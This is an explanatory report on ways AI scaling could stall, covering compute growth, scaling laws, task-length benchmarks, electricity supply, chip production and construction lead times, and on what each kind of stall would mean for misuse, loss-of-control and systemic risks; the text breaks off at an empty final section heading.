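# How AI scaling could stall, and what each kind of stall would mean for catastrophic risk

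## What drives AI progress and what would count as a stall

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have improved largely because developers keep using more computing power and data, and doing more research into better methods. Computing power, or compute, has grown the fastest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the compute used for new models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Most of that growth came from higher spending, and a smaller part from better chips. Researchers count compute in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

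A stall is a marked and lasting fall in the growth of one of these inputs, or in how much capability that input produces. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that growth will last to the end of the decade, when the largest models would be trained with about a thousand times the compute used for those of 2025. It also lists the most credible reasons the forecast could be wrong: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or electricity, or, in the other direction, AI taking over much of AI research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is less definite, saying that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, level off, keep its pace or speed up dramatically.

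### Where the compute goes

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the computing power a developer uses to produce one model, including any later refinement. Experimental compute is used for research trials aimed at finding better methods. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, including any long reasoning before it answers.

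*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had just published their accounts. Final runs would make up a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Inference is also a large expense. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

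A developer unable to buy more chips could therefore still enlarge its biggest training run by diverting chips from experiments or from serving customers. Doing so would slow its research or reduce its revenue.

### Progress as a product

Four factors multiply together to give the effective compute behind a model:

effective compute = spending on compute × FLOP per dollar × share given to training × algorithmic efficiency

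Effective compute adjusts the amount of compute for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled, and a run of a given size provides twice as much effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, uses effective compute as its core input because this one number captures both better chips and better methods.

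An investment collapse would cut spending, which was still rising steeply in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of data, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's was growing threefold a year.

FLOP per dollar improves slowly by comparison, at about 1.3-fold a year in the estimates that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects. A compute wall, meaning a physical shortage of electricity, chips or the plants that make them, would show up in this measure. Spending would continue, but buyers would bid up the price of the same machines, so each dollar would buy less compute. This has already happened in a mild form. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30%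 in the first months of 2026, and tentatively attributes the rise to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The share given to training cannot exceed 100%, so raising it provides a one-time gain rather than lasting growth. The same limit applies to a company's share of the world's compute. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and grow theirs a third faster than the total, which gives them about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

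Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains vary more. An often-cited figure is 2.8-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates 2.1-fold and attributes 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. If this finding holds, a compute wall would also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency, even though the formula treats its four factors as independent. The wall would slow those gains further by limiting the experiments that find new methods.

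Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes yearly growth of 3.57-fold in investment, 1.4-fold in hardware and 2.8-fold in algorithms, which comes to about 14-fold a year in effective compute. (Its investment figure is growth in training compute divided by growth in hardware, so any change in the share given to training is already inside it.)

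One driver of AI progress can stop growing while the others continue. Epoch AI splits the growth of training compute another way, into more chips (1.7-fold a year), longer training runs (1.5-fold) and faster chips (1.4-fold). Runs can't lengthen forever, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Epoch AI expects them to reach a sensible limit of about nine months around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 2.4-fold a year from chip numbers and chip speed alone, though developers could make up the difference by buying extra chips.

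### What compute buys: the scaling law

A data wall, where useful human-written text runs out, does not appear in the product at all. Nor do diminishing returns. Both act on the next step, in which effective compute turns into a better model. Researchers describe that step with scaling laws: formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this to the results:

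L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated by the fit.

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Part of any text is unpredictable, however well one knows the language and the subject, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with this unpredictability, the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited amount of data.

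Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests.

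*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for a public collection of web text: E of about 1.87, A of 521, B of 1,488, and 0.353 for both exponents. The first row below comes from putting Chinchilla's size and data into the formula. The other rows change one thing at a time.

| Case | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.02 |
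| Compute wall: same budget | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.02 |
| 100 times the compute, ample data | 0.035 | 0.034 | 1.94 |
| 100 times the compute, data wall | 0.015 | 0.077 | 1.96 |
| Unlimited compute, data wall | 0 | 0.077 | 1.95 |

At a compute wall, a developer can no longer lower both penalties at once. It can still lower one by raising the other, but they are already balanced, so any shift increases their sum. A data wall fixes only the data penalty. Larger models still help for a while, but even an infinitely large model trained on the same data would be slightly worse than a balanced one trained with a hundred times the compute.

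Returns to scaling diminish even without a hard limit. With these constants, each hundredfold increase in compute divides the two penalties by about 2.25. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.086, and the next lowers it by only 0.038 while using a hundred times as much compute.

E is the lowest level that one kind of error can reach on one kind of text, not a limit on intelligence. Small differences in average loss can hide large differences in ability, because the tokens that depend on following a difficult argument are a tiny part of all text. The formula also leaves out everything developers do after the text-prediction stage. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs, checked it against larger ones, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The survey *Agentic Large Language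 Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed budget. Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on far more text per parameter because it is cheaper to run afterwards, which means they will reach a data wall sooner.

### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for a programmer or an attacker. A more tangible measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of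 success to the human working time. The agent's time horizon is the working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes task difficulty. It does not mean that the agent works for two hours (agents are usually several times faster than people) or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

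In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, it warned that its tasks gave unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

METR's time horizon would reveal a stall fairly well over a few years, but less well over a few months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its task set, the doubling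 time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 with no change in the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An apparent slowdown or speedup may therefore reflect the tasks rather than a change in AI progress.

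### A slower rate and a lower ceiling

AI progress could slow, so that every ability arrives later, or some abilities could never arrive, at least with current methods. People who speak of AI "hitting a wall" tend to conflate these two possibilities.

The growth rates above show how much these can differ. An ability that needs a thousand times today's effective compute is about 2.6 years away at 14-fold growth a year. If spending froze while chips and algorithms kept improving at their old rates, growth would drop to 3.9-fold a year and the ability would be five years away. If algorithmic progress stopped as well, leaving only cheaper chips, it would be about twenty years away. Effective compute keeps growing in all three cases, so none of them is a ceiling. Epoch AI thinks a slowdown is possible around 2029, but it similarly notes that even with flat investment the stock of chips can grow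 for years, chips keep improving, and companies can train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

The data wall in the table is closer to a true ceiling, since no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.95. But it applies only to one training recipe, and a developer who finds another source of training signal can get past it. A twenty-year delay may help people preparing defences nearly as much as a ceiling would, and a delay of two and a half years much less.

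### From capability to catastrophe

The distinction matters because the dangers do not all depend on the same thing. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and each category includes some that could lead to catastrophe.

The most direct risk is misuse, in which someone uses a model to attack critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This risk depends on a few specific abilities. Once a model has them and people who would misuse it have access, slower progress in other areas does little to reduce the risk.

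Loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues classify as a malfunction, means that AI systems come to act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The level of capability matters here too, but so does whether the methods for testing and overseeing AI systems keep up with it. A slowdown helps if safety research continues during it, but it may not, because that research also needs money and compute.

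Change can also come too fast for institutions. Laws, labour markets and security services take years to adapt, and Bengio and colleagues point out that evidence about risks emerges more slowly than the capabilities do. This problem depends almost entirely on the rate of progress, so a slowdown would help even if AI eventually reached the same level.

How a stall would affect these risks depends on four things. The first is which abilities it holds back, since a shortage of text and a shortage of electricity may not hold back the same ones. The second is whether developers can get around it with better algorithms, other kinds of training or longer reasoning when the model is used, and whether those substitutes work best in the dangerous fields. The third is how long it lasts, since a grid connection takes years to build, while investors can change their minds in a quarter. The fourth is what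 accumulates during the stall, because whoever removes the obstacle can use the idle chips, unspent money and untested ideas all at once.

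## Limits from electricity supply

In 2024, Epoch AI studied what might stop training runs from growing and concluded that electricity would probably run short first, before chips. Whether it does depends partly on how much power a run needs, which is simple to calculate.

### From operations to gigawatts

Chips turn electricity into arithmetic at a rate that engineers measure in FLOP per joule. (A joule is the energy one watt delivers in one second.) Dividing a run's total FLOP by that rate gives its energy, and dividing the energy by the length of the run gives its power:

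power = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per joule × duration)

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that 10 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) would power about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 servers, which were state of the art in late 2025. At full speed, these servers could together perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second. In real runs, chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so Epoch AI assumes 30% of full speed. That gives 6 × 10^21 FLOP per second from 10^10 joules per second, or 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.

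A training run of 10^29 FLOP would be about 200 times the size of Grok 4's, the largest known in 2025. It would need about 1.7 × 10^17 joules, or 19 GW over 100 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, all the AI data centres in the world had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| The same run of 10^29 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|
| 100 days on GB200 servers | 19 GW |
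| Half as many bits per number | 10 GW |
| 270 days instead of 100 | 7 GW |
| Chips after four more years of progress | 5 GW |
| Those better chips, for 270 days | 1.9 GW |

The second row is about numerical precision. A chip can do more operations per joule if it stores each number in fewer bits. Nvidia's older H100 does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. The figures for the better chips in the table are based on efficiency continuing to improve by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for leading AI chips so far. The 270 days are the nine-month limit on useful run length.

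Applying every saving at once would overstate the total. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, projects that efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year, a range that already includes the gains from lower precision.

### Forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A training run in 2030 would use about 5,000 times as much compute, or 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts (GW), because better chips would cut the power by a factor of four, 8-bit numbers by a factor of two, and longer runs by a factor of three. Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030 and that a network of sites could get 2 to 45 GW.

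The middle of that wide range was based on the US having about 30 GW of AI data centres in 2030. The world as a whole had that much by the end of 2025, so companies have built data centres much faster than 2024 utility forecasts implied.

The joint forecast with EPRI came a year later, when the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW. Training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year, chip efficiency perhaps 1.4-fold and run length perhaps 1.15-fold, so power would have to grow by 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. With a range for each input, the forecast demand was 1 to 2 GW for the largest runs of 2028 and 4 to 16 GW for those of 2030. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power. It was least sure about the upper end, because developers might accept slower growth once they can't lengthen their runs any further.

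By late 2026 the forecast could be compared with real sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 MW. That figure covers only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add roughly a fifth. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year, which is near the bottom of the forecast range. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The ratio between the two rates almost exactly matches the 40% yearly gain in efficiency.

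Growth looks slower over the next few years. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in the second quarter of 2028, while the ten-month trend implies about 3.6 GW by then. A bigger site could still appear if developers start soon, since the list leaves out projects that have not broken ground and Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt data centre in two years or less.

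Forecasts of demand have risen. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extrapolates to 10 GW for frontier training by the end of the decade and 100 GW for all AI data centres in the US. A year earlier, EPRI had forecast "more than 50 GW" for the US. For comparison, all of US industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025.

### Where the delays come from

A large data centre normally starts with a request to connect to the grid. In the US, requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process. New power stations go through a separate queue, where the wait averaged about five years when Epoch AI looked in 2024, and a new transmission line takes about ten years. The magazine Works in Progress argues that delivering power to where it is needed is a more basic problem than choosing between gas, nuclear and solar. Generation is also short in some places. In 2025, PJM,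 which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand. Utilities also have reason to be cautious, because one that builds lines for a 5 GW customer may have to bear the cost if that customer goes bankrupt.

Gas plants are among the quickest large sources of power to build, taking under two years once the equipment is there, but the wait for turbines is long. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens had a backlog of close to 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Together, the backlogs equal more than seven years of construction at the pace of the American gas boom of 2000–2010,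 though they include many customers other than data centres. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes a slowdown in new orders, so the pressure may be easing a little.

Every site also needs transformers, which convert the voltage of the power lines to one the equipment can use. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute NYU DRI, reports that the wait for transformers has grown from 24–30 months before the AI boom to four or five years. Siemens plans to make 50% more transformers by 2030. NYU DRI also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centre capacity planned in the US for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, mainly because of power equipment.

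Permit problems and local opposition can stop a project that has everything else it needs. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports several cases from the autumn. Regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially if the project is late or never happens. Oracle's New Mexico site for OpenAI is third on Epoch AI's list of the largest planned data centres. Google halted work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and a Microsoft project in Michigan was waiting for permits.

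Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data centre capacity may materialise in the near term. First-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline, and some of their projects were probably never realistic, so the shortfall is less serious than it sounds. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a count of over 80 GW in development that could come online in the US by 2030. Half of that is still more than the world's total AI capacity at the end of 2025. When demand doubles every year, building only half the intended capacity causes a delay of about one year, provided that growth then resumes at the old rate.

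### Ways round the grid

Developers can generate their own power. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days using gas turbines, and Amazon and Meta are building large gas plants next to their biggest sites, Latitude Media reports. This avoids the wait for a grid connection but not the wait for turbines. It is also hard to do on a large scale, because a gigawatt of gas generation needs a major pipeline, like the one the New Mexico regulators refused. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. Local harm is another obstacle. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's data centre after the turbines arrived.

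Using the existing grid better could free up more power than any of this. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, which leaves much of their equipment idle the rest of the time. A study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University found that US grids could take on 76 GW of new data centres if the data centres cut their power use for the equivalent of about 22 hours a year. The Council on Foreign Relations cites roughly 100 GW from the same research, with no new power plants or lines. Batteries can cover a few hours of peak demand, though they can't replace a power station. Companies can also move some customers' requests to regions with power to spare.

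So far this potential is mostly unused. Training runs work best with steady power for months, and owners of expensive chips don't like switching them off. The spare capacity is also scattered across the country. An advisory board to the US energy secretary concluded that flexible demand helps but new firm supply is still necessary, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

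Developers can also build abroad. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates would have the computing power of two million H100 chips by early 2028, more than the 1.7 million expected at New Carlisle. Smaller sites are growing in Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. China, India and the EU also have some power lines that carry over 10 GW, while the strongest American corridors carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Building abroad has its own risks, as Google found in Finland. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz caused by the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI and slow data centre construction, though probably not derail it.

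### Spreading one run over many sites

The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, so no US plant could supply a 10 GW training run alone. Several data centres can share the run, however, because each training step uses a large batch of text that they can divide between them. Each site holds a copy of the model, processes its part of the batch and computes its own adjustments to the parameters. The sites then have to combine their adjustments before the next step, which is only practical if they can exchange them quickly.

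Epoch AI worked through an example with 23 sites in the eastern US, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That takes about 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds per step. A signal crosses the network in 24 milliseconds. Sending updates for all the parameters takes longer, but with links 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, so the run would last at most 5% longer than on a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

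Companies have tried this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Running 23 sites together would be much harder to manage, with more connections that can fail and more local authorities to satisfy. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can find them. The example is also optimistic because every site is above the 200 MW at which grid requests become slowest. Spreading out a run removes the limit on what one location can supply, but the developer still has to find 10 GW in total.

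### Moving power into training

Even if the total power available for AI stopped growing, the largest training run could still grow, because a developer can divert power to it from other uses, just as it can divert chips. A single frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and experiments and serving customers took up most of the rest. A developer short of power could serve customers from many scattered data centres, because each request is small and separate, and keep its biggest campus for training.

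Epoch AI guessed in 2024 that a company might put as much as 80% of its capacity into training at the start of a large run. If a company with a tenth of the world's AI capacity put that much into a single run, it would use 8% of the world total, about three times the 2025 share. A company with a third of the world's capacity could reach more than ten times the 2025 share. Since training compute has been growing 4.2-fold a year, this one-time gain would keep the largest runs on trend for another 10 to 20 months. During that time, the largest runs could keep growing even if total electricity use stayed flat, and anyone judging AI progress by electricity use could miss that growth.

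### A delay and a higher price

Opinions differ on how serious the shortage is. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress", and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Ostrovsky expects US supply will "probably" keep up. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can lack power for the site it wants this year and still get most of what it needs a few years later, if it is willing to pay.

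AI companies can also pay a great deal for power. The servers for a 10 GW cluster cost about $150 billion and the buildings another $90 billion. Running the cluster at full power for a year would cost about $7.6 billion at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres paid in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. Gas plants to supply it would have cost about $9 billion at that year's prices. If the electricity and the gas plants both tripled in price, the extra $33 billion would be a significant expense, but small next to the $240 billion for servers and buildings.

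Higher electricity prices would affect other customers more than AI developers. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose by 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, though some analysts blame faulty demand forecasts instead. If households come to believe that AI is raising their bills, developers will find it harder to get permits, which they can't secure simply by outbidding their neighbours.

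Electricity is therefore more likely to delay the growth of compute than to cap it. Even if the total power supply to AI stopped growing, replacing old chips with new ones would double compute about every two years. That would be a severe slowdown from the recent seven-month doubling at the largest site. A shortfall like the one Goldman Sachs describes is more plausible than a freeze, and would delay growth by roughly a year, or longer if the queues for equipment keep growing.

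The limit would probably lift slowly. Turbines and transformers ordered in 2026 will mostly arrive between 2029 and 2031, and each new connection adds at most a gigawatt or two in one region. Power could arrive faster if regulators let flexible data centres connect to existing grids straight away, which might free tens of gigawatts within a few years. If chips are delivered faster than sites with power are built, unused chips could also pile up and start running as soon as power arrived. But after two years of waiting, they would do about half as much work as newer chips with the same electricity.

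## Limits from chip production and construction times

Chips were also scarce in 2026. An AI chip ships about four months after a factory makes its processor, but building more factories takes years. Someone has to commit the money for them long before anyone knows what the extra compute will earn.

### From silicon to a finished chip

Production begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, and Epoch AI estimates that such equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. Chip factories, or fabs, use the machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the world's capacity to make advanced logic dies.

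A logic die also needs data supplied fast enough to keep it busy. The data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. In the last main step, advanced packaging, TSMC uses its CoWoS process to mount the logic die and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

A shortage at any step holds up the finished chip. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they had to wait for new capacity to get more HBM or packaging.

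Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC quickly expanded its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives an estimate of 130,000 for the end of 2026. Packaging was still in short supply that autumn, but the shortage had eased. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites a projection that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year.

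Memory was the tightest constraint on AI chip production in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. By the end of 2025, HBM made up two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

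Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) reports that SK Hynix expects the wider memory shortage to persist, possibly through 2030. The company has the money to expand. It made an operating profit of about $62 billion in one quarter and planned to spend at least $30 billion on capacity in all of 2026. But memory plants take at least two years to build and equip, and CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes an industry afraid of building too much and causing another price collapse. In the meantime, memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to HBM. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that SK Hynix has gone furthest in making this switch, which leaves less memory for phones and computers.

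The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the main limit is now wafers for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which many of the newest AI chips use, rather than memory. ksinq (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects AI to take about 60% of those wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would allow 1.4 times as many AI wafers without any new fabs. After that, taking every remaining wafer from phones and computers would add only another 16%, and further growth would require new capacity. Memory probably limited chip production more in 2026, but wafers could easily become the tighter limit in 2027 or 2028.

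In October 2026, TSMC said it expected chip supply to be tighter in 2027, even after checking whether customers would have the power and money to use the chips, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (Park, 2026). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026). TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, but capacity for its newest processes grows much faster, and Wei expects output from the 2-nanometre process to double in 2027.

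Lithography machines seem to have been a smaller problem. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), but by October it described equipment supply as tight.

Growth in packaging also looks likely to slow. TSMC plans to expand its capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, growing about 1.4-fold a year after nearly doubling in both 2025 and 2026. If chips also keep getting 1.4 times faster each year, the compute TSMC can package would still roughly double every year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk that capacity will grow faster at first. TSMC could still change its plans for 2028, because packaging equipment takes only seven to nine months to arrive.

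### Why bigger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that construction times will slow the growth of compute even if no resource runs out. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows how much money it would make. They therefore expect investors to pay for a smaller increase first, wait until the resulting models are on sale, and then decide whether to continue.

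How long they have to wait depends on the size of the project:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
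| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The investment figures are for a single AI company's compute, not the price of the building. Edelman and Ho estimate from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When they wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

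The delay is five years instead of two because delays accumulate, even though going from $15 billion to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. In a simplified version of the calculation, OpenAI needs a little over five yearly rounds of investment, growing 2.2-fold a year. If each round takes four months longer than the one before, and investors fund it only after seeing the results of the last, the same rounds take more than nine years.

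Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own argument. Investors might not have to wait for a product if they could use better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, to predict what a larger model would earn. Companies can also build faster, as xAI did with its 122-day data centre, and apply for permits before they have the funding. A government could speed things up with a huge upfront investment, and robots or AI might eventually shorten construction. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but they think lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, which in the simplified version would cut the delay to under a year and a half.

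The slowdown would also take time to affect the largest training runs. Edelman and Ho think developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

### What companies built in 2025 and 2026

Spending on compute has so far sped up. In late 2026, OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold in Edelman and Ho's calculation. Gigawatt data centres have also taken two years or less to build, which is at or below the bottom of the range in the table.

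This is only a weak test, because most of the predicted delay comes later. No AI company had $300 billion of compute, the level at which new fabs are needed, according to the table. But the companies' combined demand had already reached that point. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call.

Some of those projects are much quicker than the four to five years in the table. TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, that month and plans to start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. The true lead time may be longer, because an announcement can come well after planning starts. TSMC also brought forward its second fab in Arizona to the third quarter of 2027. It can also convert equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre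 chips, which adds capacity without a new building. But developing an entirely new process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts", according to Wei.

The assumption that investors wait for results before funding more capacity has held up less well. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion based on its customers' forecasts, and analysts' average forecast for 2027 was $75 billion. Long-term agreements already covered more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. When companies order the next round of capacity before the last one has paid off, the rounds overlap and the delays don't add up in the same way. If longer lead times delayed the whole series only once, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2032.

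But customers can become unwilling to pay in advance. Between mid-2026 and late October, SK Hynix's shares lost half their value, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If customers start waiting for proof of returns again, Edelman and Ho's longer delay becomes more plausible. Lead times will probably slow compute growth, but the five-year figure depends on investors becoming more cautious than they were in 2025 and 2026.

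### The shortest possible training run

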